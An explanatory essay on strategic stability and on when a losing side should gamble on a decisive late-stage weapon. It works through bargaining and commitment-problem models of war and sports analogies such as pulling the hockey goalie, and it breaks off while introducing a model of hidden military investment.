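# Strategic stability when one side may gamble on a decisive late-stage capability

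## The contest, the capability and what stability means

Most analysts use "strategic stability" to mean a condition between two armed rivals in which neither has a reason to strike first in a crisis or to start a new build-up. The idea grew out of American thinking about nuclear war in the late 1950s. It is harder to apply when one rival is losing and could stake its resources on a weapon or technology that would reverse the result.

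In a simple version, two sides contest a prize worth 1, such as a disputed province. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize, and each side loses 0.1 in lives, money and destruction. The trailing side, meaning the one more likely to lose if the contest goes on as it is, wins with probability 0.2, and the leading side wins with probability 0.8. The trailing side's engineers propose a weapon that would take years to build and use much of the budget. It might never work, but if it did, it would win the contest outright. Such a weapon is a late capability. Building it is a gamble, meaning that it offers a higher chance of winning than carrying on does, but costs more or leads to a worse result if it fails.

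### What makes the capability different from other weapons

Six properties of the capability matter: cost, build time, chance of working, decisiveness, visibility, and vulnerability while unfinished. The effect of each is easiest to see if we imagine the capability without it.

If the capability cost nothing, the trailing side would always try for it. If it took no time to build, the leading side would have no chance to react before it was finished. If it were certain to work, the trailing side's prospects would no longer be 0.2 once the project began.

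In practice nobody knows the cost, the date or the odds very well. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) reported that his colleagues had reviewed early claims about missiles and aircraft and found large errors, nearly all of them optimistic. The less the forecasters had known, the more optimistic they had been. The estimated cost of one missile rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to about $2 million in 1957. A trailing side weighing a gamble has to rely on estimates of this kind and has more reason than most to want to believe them.

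A late capability differs from ordinary rearmament in being decisive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for a decisive military advantage from superintelligent AI, and they apply to other capabilities too. The gain must be sudden, because a gradual one gives rivals time to keep pace, and it must defeat the deterrents they already have. A project that only moved the trailing side from 0.2 to 0.25 would meet neither condition, and the leading side could tolerate it.

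Visibility is the probability that the leading side detects the trailing side's work on the capability in time to act. At zero visibility, the leading side can act only on general suspicion. Vulnerability is separate, because the leading side may know all about a project and still be unable to reach it. It can then only bargain, build something of its own or attack the trailing side as a whole. When a project is both visible and vulnerable, the leading side can try to destroy it before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman make the same point about any project that rivals recognise early as decisive. A project large enough to decide a contest is harder to keep secret because it tends to need factories, test sites and a great many people.

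### Three kinds of stability

Whether a decisive late-stage capability is stabilising depends on what "stability" means. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) cites the American arms negotiator Edward Warner, who found the term used in three senses: the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them, the absence of armed conflict between nuclear states, and peaceful relations in general. Official usage has often been close to the first and narrowest sense. A joint US–Soviet statement of June 1990, quoted in PIR Center's *Updating the Concept of Strategic Stability* (2023), referred to "removing incentives for a nuclear first strike." The narrow sense is also the useful one for analysing a late capability, because such a capability can weaken the incentive to strike first while strengthening the incentive to build more weapons, or the reverse.

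Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how it fails, which Pollack retold in a 2017 talk to the American Physical Society. A homeowner and a burglar meet with guns drawn. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each fears that the other will shoot out of the same fear. Analysts use the narrower term first-strike stability when they consider only the weapons balance, such as how well silos can withstand attack and how accurate missiles are. Acton treats first-strike stability as necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability, because pressure, bad advice and misperception can also push a leader to fire.

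Arms-race stability means that neither side gains by starting a new build-up. Acton argues that arms-race stability and crisis stability are the same phenomenon at different speeds. A state that fears a first strike can use its weapons within minutes, raise their alert level within hours, redeploy existing ones within months, or build new ones over years. In his example, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned early in 1962 that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. This helped persuade him to send missiles to Cuba, and worries about survivability also seem to have contributed to a longer build-up at home.

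A late capability belongs at the slow end of Acton's scale, but he counts a build-up as an instability only when fear of a first strike drives it. A trailing side may build simply because it is losing, even if nobody is about to attack it. The broader definition, under which any gain from a build-up counts, fits this case better.

Neither definition covers a war already under way, where the issue is how soon the two sides can agree to stop. The prospect of a new weapon can delay an agreement. A government that would otherwise have accepted poor terms may fight on because its scientists have promised the weapon for the following year.

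A measure can therefore help stability in one respect and harm it in another. Mobile missiles are hard to find, which weakens the case for striking them first, but a rival may see the programme to build them as aggressive and respond with its own. Pollack's example is preparing to launch missiles on warning of an attack. This should discourage an attack, but it also means that a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

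### Deterrence, and two reasons to attack early

To deter a rival is to persuade it that attacking will not pay. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, writes the condition as an inequality. The attacker holds back when

(benefit of winning × probability of winning) − cost of fighting < payoff from the status quo.

In the example, attacking is worth 1 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to the leading side, so it holds back if peace gives it more than 0.7. The trailing side can lower that figure in two ways. It can strengthen its defences, which reduces the leading side's probability of winning, or it can threaten to destroy things the leading side values, which raises the cost of fighting. Strategists call the first deterrence by denial and the second deterrence by punishment. Raising the trailing side's chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the value of attacking to 0.6, and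 so does adding 0.1 to the leading side's costs.

Denial and punishment differ in how convincing they are and in what they demand of a weak side. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a RAND study, cites Glenn Snyder's argument that denial is more convincing because a rival can see defensive forces but must guess at the intentions behind a threat of punishment. Nakao's model shows why a much weaker side may choose punishment anyway. In his illustrative numbers, a defender with a quarter of the attacker's forces wins about one war in 65, and a defender with half of them wins one in nine. When a defender is this weak, spending a little more on defence barely improves its chances, while each unit of punishment adds the same amount to the attacker's losses. The result depends on his assumption that the odds of winning rise more than proportionately with strength, but it fits his example, North Korea,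 well.

It also suggests why a late capability might tempt a weak side. Small gains in conventional strength barely improve that side's chances of winning, while the capability could raise them sharply.

A threat of punishment is worth only what survives the attack it is supposed to prevent. Wohlstetter's complaint in 1958 was that most commentators had skipped this step. He listed six hurdles for a retaliating force:

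- operating steadily in peacetime within a feasible budget
- surviving the enemy's attack
- making and communicating the decision to retaliate
- reaching enemy territory
- getting through the air defences
- destroying the target despite shelters and evacuation

One journalist had assumed that ten obsolete bombers carrying ten hydrogen bombs would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter estimated that, even if the bombers were dispersed and sheltered, the odds of one surviving were about one in a million. A side has a secure second strike if its force can clear all six hurdles and still do unacceptable damage.

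Wohlstetter expected the United States to struggle to keep a second-strike capability in the 1960s. According to The Defense Post (2024), the balance was sturdier than he feared because the Minuteman and Polaris missiles, deployed from 1960, could survive a Soviet attack and retaliate. Both systems were still unproven when Wohlstetter wrote, and he had warned against expecting miracles from them. They ended up removing a reason to strike first, though they secured only the ability to retaliate, not to win. A capability that could destroy the other side's second-strike forces would instead create a reason to strike first.

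That prospect can provoke two kinds of early attack, which *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) distinguishes by the fear behind them. A pre-emptive attack comes from the belief that the rival is about to strike, and it makes sense only if striking first carries an advantage. A preventive attack comes from the expectation that the rival will be stronger later, and it can make sense without that advantage. The usual examples are Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 for pre-emption and its 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, for prevention. While a late capability is being built, it mainly raises the danger of a preventive attack. As it nears use, pre-emption becomes a danger too.

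### Why rational sides should not fight at all

The possibility of bargaining complicates the leading side's reasons to attack. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, pointed out that war always destroys something, so two sides who could foresee the likely result should prefer to agree to it without fighting and keep what the war would have destroyed.

In the example, fighting is worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the trailing side and 0.7 to the leading side, for a total of 0.8. War destroys the other 0.2. Any settlement that gives the trailing side more than 0.1 and less than 0.3 of the prize therefore leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It exists whenever war destroys value, however lopsided the odds. Slantchev (2014) notes in *National Security Strategy* that even a side certain to lose keeps some bargaining power. With a zero chance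 of winning, the trailing side could still hold out for a little under 0.1, because the leading side would lose that much by fighting, even if it won.

Military odds therefore also matter in peacetime. Suppose each side holds half the province. Fighting is worth 0.7 to the leading side, more than the 0.5 it holds, so the trailing side has to concede some of its share, and if both are rational it does so without a war. If a finished capability raised the trailing side's chance of winning to 0.9, the bargaining range for its share would move to between 0.8 and 1, and the leading side would have to make concessions instead. The trailing side can therefore want the capability just to get better terms, without wanting a war.

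Fearon's result assumes that the sides can divide the prize or compensate each other in some other way, which he thinks they usually can. It also assumes that neither side is so fond of risk that it would prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to a guaranteed half. Fearon compares a leader who would to a compulsive gambler and doubts there have been many. This second assumption is less safe for a losing side that has a gamble available than for states in general. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, treat the bargaining view as the field's standard theory of war and name doubts about the rationality of decision-makers as its main challenge. They add that leaders often face different incentives from those of their states. A ruler who expects to lose office, or worse, after any defeat may care little whether the country keeps 0.1 of the prize or nothing.

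Fearon gives two main explanations for why wars still happen, and a late capability bears on both. The first is that a side may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose the trailing side has a secret project close to completion and privately puts its chance of winning at 0.6. It will refuse any share under 0.5, while the leading side, still assuming that chance is 0.2, will concede no more than 0.3. Talking may not close the gap, because proof of the project could show the leading side where to attack, and a trailing side with no project would also have reason to claim one. The second is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. The trailing side may sincerely accept 0.2 today, but nothing obliges it to stay content with that share once it has a working weapon, and the leading side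 can see this in advance. Lake and Wan extend the same reasoning to wars already in progress and argue that these end when the obstacle that blocked a settlement goes away.

### The comparison to make

The effect of a late capability is the difference between the contest as it stands, with odds of 0.2 and costs of 0.1 for each side, and the same contest when one side can try to build the capability. The comparison has to start when the project becomes possible, because a war fought to stop the weapon counts as much as a war won with it. It also needs more than one measure, since a capability could make war rarer but far more destructive. The measures are whether the capability makes war more or less likely, and whether it makes the wars that do occur longer or shorter and more or less destructive.

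## When a losing side should gamble

Two rivals can agree on what a late capability would cost and how likely it is to work, and still reach opposite decisions about building it. Let q be the chance that it works and k its cost, measured as a share of the prize. If it works, its owner wins. If it fails, its owner loses, because the money and people that went into it were missing elsewhere. A side that carries on without it wins with probability w. Fighting costs each side 0.1 either way, so carrying on is worth w − 0.1 and gambling is worth q − k − 0.1. The 0.1 cancels, and gambling is the better choice when

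q − k > w.

Suppose q is 0.35 and k is 0.1, so the gamble is worth q − k = 0.25. The trailing side, with a 20% chance of winning if it doesn't gamble (w = 0.2), gains 0.05 by gambling. The leading side, with w = 0.8, would lose 0.55, because its chance of winning would fall from 80% to 35% and it would also lose the 0.1. These choices don't require either side to be risk-seeking or risk-averse.

The trailing side's gain is small enough for an ordinary mistake to wipe it out. If engineers estimate a 0.35 chance of success and the true chance is 0.25, the project is worth only 0.15 after its cost of 0.1, and the side is worse off for trying it. The project is also worth only 0.15 if the estimate is right but the cost is 0.2. Wohlstetter's record of optimistic weapons estimates suggests that neither error would be unusual.

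Such a project is also hard to stop, because money already spent should not affect the decision to continue. Suppose the trailing side has spent half the money when its estimate of q falls to 0.28. It would not start the project at that estimate, since 0.28 − 0.1 is less than 0.2. But it has only 0.05 left to spend, and 0.28 − 0.05 is more than 0.2, so it should finish.

Losing after a failed gamble may also be worse than losing without one. If the victor would impose a harsher peace, worth d less to the loser, the condition becomes q − k − (1 − q)d > w. With d = 0.1, the left side falls to 0.185, and the trailing side should not gamble. The leading side can therefore discourage a gamble by reserving its harshest terms for an opponent that gambles and loses. If it has already promised those terms in any case, d is zero and a failed gamble brings no harsher peace.

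### Paying for a wider spread of results

Throughout a contest, each side chooses between plans with predictable results and plans that could turn out much better or much worse. Betting on a single decisive project is the extreme form of this choice. The standard deviation, or its square, the variance, measures how widely a plan's results could vary. Suppose the trailing side expects to finish one point behind, and the final margin follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. It wins if the margin is above zero, which happens 16% of the time. If it switches to a plan with the same mean but a standard deviation of 2, more of the curve lies above zero and it wins 31% of the time. The leading side's chance drops from 84% to 69%, although neither side has become stronger.

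Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, puts this into a formula for sport. The chance of winning rises with

Z = (own mean score − rival's mean score) ÷ √(own variance + rival's variance).

An underdog's best plan can be one that loses by more on average. An underdog has a negative Z, which it can bring closer to zero by improving its average or by widening the spread, and it can trade a worse average for a wider spread. In the example, the riskier plan moves Z from −1 to −0.5. That plan would still be better if it lowered the trailing side's average by most of another point, because Z only returns to −1 when the average falls to −2.

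But Z stays below zero no matter how wide the spread is, so the trailing side's chance of winning stays below one half. To make that side the favourite, a capability has to add strength as well as uncertainty.

Skinner's basketball example shows how the decision to gamble depends on the expected points lost and the time left. A team makes half its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots. Switching to threes cuts its expected score by 10% and raises the variance by 90%. Against an opponent that makes 55% of its two-point shots, the switch improves the team's chance of winning once it trails by more than about 0.39 points for each possession remaining. That is a deficit of about four points with ten possessions left, or about twenty with fifty left.

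His American football example is closer to a late capability. A run gains 3 yards and works 90% of the time, a short pass gains 10 yards and works 25% of the time, and a long pass gains 50 yards and works 2% of the time. The average gains are 2.7 yards, 2.5 yards and 1 yard. The long pass has by far the lowest average, but it becomes the best choice when the team needs more than about 4.9 yards from each remaining play. Skinner notes that the bell curve is less accurate for this last switch, because a team relying on the long pass usually needs it to work just once. The same is true of a weapon that either works or doesn't, so q − k > w is the better guide there, while the variance formula suits the many smaller risks that a side can take along the way.

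Those smaller risks help little in a long contest, because luck averages out. If the trailing side with a 16% chance had to fight four such rounds and add up the margins, its expected deficit would quadruple while the standard deviation would only double, and its chance of winning would fall to about 2%. An underdog therefore wants a short contest, and if it can't have one, it needs a single risk too large to average out.

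The leading side wants to avoid gambles, and it may be willing to concede something to do so. Skinner advises a team with a lead to give its opponent one certain point rather than a 50% chance of two. The average is the same, but the certain point makes a comeback less likely. A winning government makes much the same trade when it offers its rival a modest concession to drop a risky project.

### The pulled goalkeeper

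An ice hockey team that is behind near the end of a match may gamble by replacing its goalkeeper with a sixth attacker, leaving its own net empty. In *Pulling the Goalie*, Asness and Brown (2018) calculated when a team should do this, using scoring rates from the 2015–16 season of the National Hockey League (NHL), the main North American professional league. With both goalkeepers in place, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. Removing one goalkeeper roughly triples his team's chance, to 1.97%, and raises the opponent's more than sixfold, to 4.30%.

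Pulling the goalkeeper is therefore a bad move measured in goals, but a team that loses by two goals is no worse off in the league table than one that loses by one. Asness and Brown worked backwards from the final whistle in ten-second steps. At each step they compared the expected league points from pulling the goalkeeper with those from leaving him in, assuming the best decisions afterwards. They found that a team one goal behind should pull him with 6 minutes 10 seconds left, a team two behind with 13 minutes left, and a team three behind before the last of the three periods begins. They call the move insurance because it lowers the risk of losing the match, although it raises the risk of losing heavily.

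The right time to gamble depends on how often teams score. If every scoring rate doubled, a team one goal down should gamble about 3 minutes from the end, and if every rate halved, it should gamble more than 12 minutes from the end. When chances are rare, a team has to start looking for them earlier. A capability that arrives late is a very rare chance and takes years to build, so the trailing side has to decide to build it early, quite possibly before its leaders have admitted to themselves that they are losing.

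Coaches wait much longer to pull their goalies than Asness and Brown recommend. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Here's why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier* (2022), the data analyst Meghan Hall found that the average pull came with 1:13 left in 2013–14 and 1:37 left in the season to March 2021. Coaches have since started pulling goalies even earlier. Lambert (2026), a former NHL assistant coach, says the statistically sound time is with two and a half minutes left for a team down one goal, and 4 to 4.5 minutes left for a team down two.

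The exact best time to pull the goalie is debatable. For a team trailing by one goal, the earlier studies that Asness and Brown list mostly recommend doing it with about one and a half to four minutes left. Many of those studies used data from an era with more goals. But Asness and Brown find that waiting until the last minute would make sense only if the sixth attacker were at least 60% less useful than the data show.

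The best time to gamble also depends on what a side knows and whether it can reverse the decision. Zaman and Tan's *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play into Account* assumes that a hockey coach who changes his mind must wait about a minute for play to stop before the goalkeeper can return. For a team one goal down, it puts the best time to pull him at 550 seconds from the end if play restarts near the opponent's net, 330 seconds if it restarts in the middle and 10 seconds if it restarts near the team's own net. With a delay of 20 seconds, the best time for a restart near the opponent's net moves to 900 seconds from the end. A gamble that a side can call off quickly is worth trying much sooner. Most weapons programmes are hard to reverse, because a side cannot recover the factories and years it put into them.

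Asness and Brown think coaches hold back from pulling the goalkeeper early partly because they are rewarded for looking competent, which is not quite the same as winning. A coach who loses 2–1 after pulling the goalkeeper late can say that his team played hard and was unlucky. If he pulls the goalkeeper with ten minutes left and loses 5–0, everybody blames him, even though the team is no worse off than if it had lost 2–1.

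### When both rivals choose their risks

A hockey team that is ahead can't stop its opponent from pulling its goalie, but in most rivalries both sides have some control over how risky the contest becomes. *A Stochastic Differential Game with Safe and Risky Choices* (McNamara, 1988) is an early model of this. In the game, a number moves partly at random until a fixed deadline. One player wants it to finish above zero and the other wants it to finish below. They can control the size of the random movements but not the underlying trend.

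Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, study a rivalry in which two players receive payoffs continuously. Each player's payoff at any moment rises with their lead over the other but stays between a fixed minimum and maximum. The players' choices together determine how much the lead fluctuates, but don't change it on average. Anderson and Cabral prove that patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

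This is because the payoffs are limited. A player close to the maximum has little to gain from a bigger lead and a lot to lose from a smaller one. The opposite is true for a player close to the minimum. Patience matters because the reward for catching up comes later.

Anderson and Cabral also found a condition under which both players take risks while neither is far ahead, so one soon takes a clear lead. Under the simple rule, by contrast, two sides with equal chances (w = 0.5) would both turn down the capability in the example, which is worth only 0.25. In Anderson and Cabral's game, extra risk does not lower a player's average result, and near-equals may accept it. Earlier gambles can therefore determine which side ends up trailing.

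A trailing side also has to decide what kind of gamble to take. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, imagined two laboratories with fixed budgets that choose between two lines of research in each period. If they choose the same line, both succeed or both fail, and the gap between them does not change. If they choose different lines, their results are independent and the gap can change. The leader therefore wants to choose the same line as the laggard, while the laggard wants to choose a different one.

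When the two lines are equally promising, each laboratory chooses at random. When one is slightly better, the leader takes it more often and the laggard less often. The laggard accepts poorer odds to differ from the leader, and on average it falls further behind. If one line is far better, both take it and the effect disappears.

Cabral compares research races to sailing. In a race between two boats, the leader copies the other's course, so a change in the wind helps or harms both. With several boats, the leader can't copy them all, and he suspects that research races with more than two entrants are similarly messy. The advice for a trailing state facing one main rival is to look for a weapon the rival is not already building, even if that weapon's prospects are somewhat worse.

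### Leaders with their own necks at stake

This analysis treats each side as a single decision-maker, but a leader's incentives can differ from those of the side they lead. The hockey coach's incentives make him more cautious than his team would like, while a head of government's can make them more willing to gamble than their country would like.

In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) modelled a public that wants to control a leader who knows more than it does about a foreign conflict. The public can't tell whether a decision to fight was wise at the time, so it has to judge by the result, and it removes leaders whose wars go badly. This discourages reckless wars, but the public sometimes removes a leader who made the best possible decision and was unlucky.

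Downs and Rocke's main point is that a leader will continue a war that is going badly even when a well-informed public would end it. A leader who stops will lose office because the war has failed so far, but one who continues might keep office if the war turns around. Downs and Rocke call this gambling for resurrection and regard it as a side effect of removing leaders who fail in war. The same rule deters leaders from military adventures, so promising to forgive failed wars would lead to more of them.

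Suppose the leader stays in office only if the country wins, and the country pays for the project. The gamble inequality for the leader is then q > w, because he does not bear the cost k. If a poorer version of the capability has q = 0.25 and k = 0.1, it is worth 0.15 to the country, less than the 0.2 it already has. The leader still orders the project to start, because he compares 0.25 with 0.2.

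A defeated leader can also suffer worse than losing office. In *War and Punishment* (2000), the political scientist Hein Goemans compared the fates of leaders after small and disastrous defeats, and found that they depend on the regime. Democratic leaders tend to lose office after either, but after a small defeat they are usually otherwise unharmed. Dictators can often stay in power after a small defeat by repressing their opponents, but may be killed after a disastrous one. Both therefore have a reason to accept a small defeat rather than risk a disastrous one.

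Leaders of in-between regimes, which exclude much of the population from power but can't fully repress it, are in a worse position. Even a small defeat exposes them to exile, prison or death, and a disaster can add little to that. In the inequality, d is zero for them personally, whatever it is for their country. Goemans expected such leaders to fight on when they learn that they are losing, and even to raise their war aims, because only a large gain would save them. His detailed cases come from the First World War, with imperial Germany as the chief example of the in-between type, so they are a narrow base for a claim about regimes in general.

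Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, built a model in which both leaders can make a war riskier. The outcome is a share of the prize between 0 and 1. Each leader has n supporters, each of whom backs him with a probability s that rises with his country's share, and he stays in office if at least half of them do. His chance of staying is approximately

Φ[√n × (s − ½)],

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the bell curve. Plotted against the country's share, this gives an S-shaped curve. The slope is steep around the point where he has half his supporters, and nearly flat at both ends.

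In one example, a leader has 200 supporters, each of whom backs him with a probability equal to the country's share. If the war is heading for a share of 0.4, he has an 8% chance of staying in office. A strategy that leads to 0.2 or 0.6 with equal probability keeps the average at 0.4 but raises his chance of staying to 46%. A leader who expects 0.6 has a 92% chance of staying, and an even gamble between 0.4 and 0.8 would cut it to 54%.

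Fearon's doubt about risk-loving leaders applied to leaders who would prefer a gamble across the whole range of outcomes. Goemans and Fey's argument requires only a leader who prefers a gamble when the expected result would remove him from office.

In this game, one side either offers a settlement or gambles, and the other side can accept the offer or gamble itself. If the first side has gambled, the second can add risk but not remove it. When the leading side makes the offer, it could buy off the trailing leader with a better share than the war is likely to give him. Whether it does so depends on whose supporters are harder to satisfy. If the trailing leader needs a larger share to stay in office than the leading side's leader does, terms good enough for him would endanger the leading side's leader, who prefers to let the gamble go ahead. If the trailing leader needs a smaller share, the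 two settle.

The obstacle in this model is that supporters can't commit themselves to keeping a leader who has done badly, even if such a promise would have stopped him from gambling. Nobody hides anything or misjudges the odds. The model also makes generous assumptions. War has no costs, and a leader can choose any gamble with the right average, whereas real governments have a few options, most of them bad. The order of play also matters, because the trailing side's endangered leader always gambles when that side makes the only offer. Goemans and Fey expect their main results to survive a fuller exchange of offers, though they do not work one out.

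### Losses and the appetite for risk

A simpler explanation for why losing sides gamble may be that people dislike accepting a loss. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, and each further unit of loss hurts a little less than the one before. Offered a certain loss of 3,000 or an 80% chance of losing 4,000, most people take the gamble, although they lose 3,200 on average. When the same sums are gains, most people take the certain 3,000.

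A government that still thinks of a lost province as its own may see any compromise peace as a certain loss and a desperate project as a chance to avoid it. It might then gamble even when q − k is below w, where gambling fails the simple inequality and is not in the country's interest.

One reason to be careful with this theory, though it fits the popular picture of desperate losers fairly well, is that its prediction depends on the government's reference point. If a government held half the province before the war and still measures outcomes against that, a settlement worth 0.2 is a loss, and the theory predicts risk-taking. The theory predicts caution if the government has since accepted that it will lose everything, because the same settlement is then a gain. Outsiders can seldom tell which reference point applies, and a historian who infers it from the government's decision has already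 assumed that the theory is correct.

People answering questions with stated odds are also in a very different situation from a cabinet that argues for weeks about odds nobody knows. Committees may correct their members' mistakes or make them worse, and senior government leaders are not typical of the general population.

The other explanations are also hard to rule out, because they predict much the same behaviour. Goemans and Fey derive an S-shaped curve like the one in prospect theory from a leader's wish to keep his job, without assuming anything about psychology. A losing government might gamble because q − k > w, because it is protecting its leader, or because it refuses to accept a loss. To single out the last reason, one would need a case in which a leader took a gamble that was a poor bet both for the country and for the leader personally.

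Hockey coaches gamble too little even when they are facing a loss. Asness and Brown compare them with investors who hold on to falling shares because selling would make the loss final. If a coach whose team is two goals down pulls the goalkeeper early, the other team will very often score a third, and the match is lost with ten minutes still to play. So a dislike of losses can also discourage a gamble that is likely to bring defeat sooner. On present evidence, psychology seems better treated as something that may shift a leader's threshold for gambling, in either direction, than as the main reason why losing sides gamble.

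### Leading sides that build and losing sides that decline

The simple rule makes gambling look like a loser's habit, mostly because of one assumption: that a side whose project fails then loses the contest. A rich side might pay for the capability out of spare resources and fight on exactly as before if it failed. The project then helps in those cases where the side would otherwise have lost, and it is worth building when

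q × (1 − w) > k.

For the leading side, q × (1 − w) is 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07. That is less than the cost of 0.1, so it still declines, but it would build if the cost fell to 0.05. A side that is ahead would then be accepting a modest cost to insure against an unlikely defeat.

The leading side has a much stronger reason to build the weapon when its rival is building one. If only the trailing side gambles, the leading side's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.65. Suppose the leading side responds by building the same weapon out of spare resources, and that the weapon works for both sides or for neither, as in Cabral's research race. If the weapon works, which has probability 0.35, the two weapons cancel out and the leading side's chance returns to 0.8. If it doesn't, the trailing side has wasted its effort and loses. The leading side now wins with probability 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 = 0.93, and the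 gain of 0.28 from responding is easily worth 0.1.

A trailing side that expects to be copied has no reason to start, because its chance of winning would be only 0.07. The leading side's ability to copy may therefore be enough to deter it, provided the leading side can see the project in time. If visibility is low, the leading side has to build its own weapon on suspicion, as the United States did in the Second World War for fear of a German atomic bomb. The calculation also assumes that two such weapons cancel out, which is false if whoever uses one first gains the advantage.

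Extreme means can suit a winning side for another reason. *Moving Forward vs. Inflicting Costs in a Random-Walk Model of War* (Nakao, 2019) describes two evenly matched armies fighting over a line of forts. In each period, a side can try to take a fort, surrender, or punish its opponent, which does heavy damage but gains no ground. A side that is far behind surrenders, and a side does best to punish only when it is well ahead, because pausing its advance might otherwise let the opponent recover.

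In Nakao's numerical example, each army starts with six forts and would surrender after losing five. Once punishment harms the victim more than about three times as much as an ordinary battle, the losing side surrenders after losing four. His historical example is the American use of atomic bombs against Japan in 1945, when the United States had nearly won. But the losing side in his model has no option to gamble on an unlikely victory, so its readiness to surrender doesn't show that it would refuse such a gamble.

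Whether a losing side should gamble on a long shot depends on the settlement it is offered. With the original capability, gambling is worth 0.35 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.15 to the trailing side, after subtracting 0.1 each for the gamble and the fighting. Any settlement that gives it more than 0.15 of the prize is better. The leading side would get 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 from fighting against the gamble, so it should be willing to concede up to 0.45. The trailing side has no need to gamble if it gets a settlement between 0.15 and 0.45. Without the capability, the range of settlements was 0.1 to 0.3.

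Some leaders have seen the choice this way. In January 1917, the German foreign secretary, Arthur Zimmermann, said he would be the first to reject unrestricted submarine warfare if someone showed him a way to a reasonable peace (quoted in Goemans and Fey). For the German leadership, a "reasonable" peace meant gains large enough to keep the old order in power at home, and Britain was not going to offer that.

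Even a reasonable offer can founder on the commitment problem, if the trailing side could accept it and go on building in secret.

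## Attacking before the capability is finished

A late capability takes the trailing side years to build, and the leading side can attack during those years even if it never expects to be attacked itself. In Fearon's account, a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. German leaders before 1914 expected a stronger Russia to press harder in the Balkans, at the expense of their ally Austria-Hungary, even if it never went to war. Russia had a commitment problem. It could not credibly promise restraint, because it would have gained by breaking the promise once it was stronger.

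### Why the trailing side cannot always buy time

Slantchev sets out the problem over two periods, today and tomorrow. The two sides divide a prize worth 1 in each period, and a side that wins a war today takes the prize in both periods. As before, the leading side wins with probability 0.8, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Suppose for now that the trailing side's weapon is certain to work and will raise that side's chance of winning from 0.2 today to 0.9 tomorrow.

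Attacking today is worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 to the leading side. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize today, worth 1. Tomorrow the trailing side could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, so it will concede no more than 0.2. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, which is less than 1.5, so the leading side attacks.

The trailing side would prefer to avoid this war, which is worth only 0.3 to it. To match the 1.5 that war is worth to the leading side, it would have to give up everything today and 0.5 tomorrow, and the leading side has no reason to believe the promise about tomorrow.

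In general, war follows in this two-period version when

shift in power > what the trailing side can concede today + both sides' costs of fighting.

The trailing side can offer at most its current 0.2 chance of winning, and the costs add up to 0.2. A weapon that raises its chance by more than 0.4 therefore leads to war, while one that raises it by 0.3, to 0.5, leaves room for a deal. A weaker side has less to offer, so if its chance today were 0.05, a shift of more than 0.25 would be enough to lead to war.

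Fearon's own model has no last period. He finds that the declining side attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining side's cost of war, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that each side gives to the next period compared with this one. For patient sides δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side almost vanishes. With δ = 0.9, and a war that costs the declining side a whole period's prize, a rise from 0.2 to 0.24 is enough to cause an attack.

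Such a small trigger comes from assuming that a side pays for the war once and then enjoys the prize for ever. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumes instead that war permanently destroys a fraction d of the prize. Very patient sides then fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in the trailing side's chance of winning. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, Δ has to exceed 0.25. This seems the better guide to a war that ruins much of what the two sides are fighting over, and Fearon's version may suit a short campaign with little lasting damage.

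Powell's more general result is that bargaining fails when power shifts in one period by more than the value that peace would save. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size. If a rise of 0.7 came in seven equal steps, the two sides could renegotiate after each one. A late capability, such as a bomb, rarely allows this because it is slow to build and most of its effect comes only when it is finished.

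The leading side has less reason to attack if the weapon might fail. Suppose that it works with probability 0.35, as in the earlier gamble, and that failure leaves the odds where they were. The leading side could then get up to 0.2 tomorrow if the weapon works and up to 0.9 if it doesn't, for an average of up to 0.655. To match the 1.5 it would get from attacking, it needs another 0.845 today, which is about what it could get from an ordinary settlement. The leading side can therefore tolerate a project that is unlikely to succeed, at least while the trailing side builds the weapon openly and concedes enough in today's settlement. The danger of an attack grows as the project's prospects improve, and once the chance of success passes about 57%, attacking becomes the leading side's only good option.

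### Building as a choice

In the simplest of these models, power shifts regardless of what the two sides do, as it might when one economy grows faster than another. But a government chooses whether to build a weapon, and it can choose not to if it expects to be attacked for building one. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from such military investments, and that the risk of war then depends on what the rival can see.

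In their model, the weaker side first chooses whether to invest. The investment changes the military balance only after a delay. During the delay, the stronger side, which may or may not have detected the investment, chooses whether to attack.

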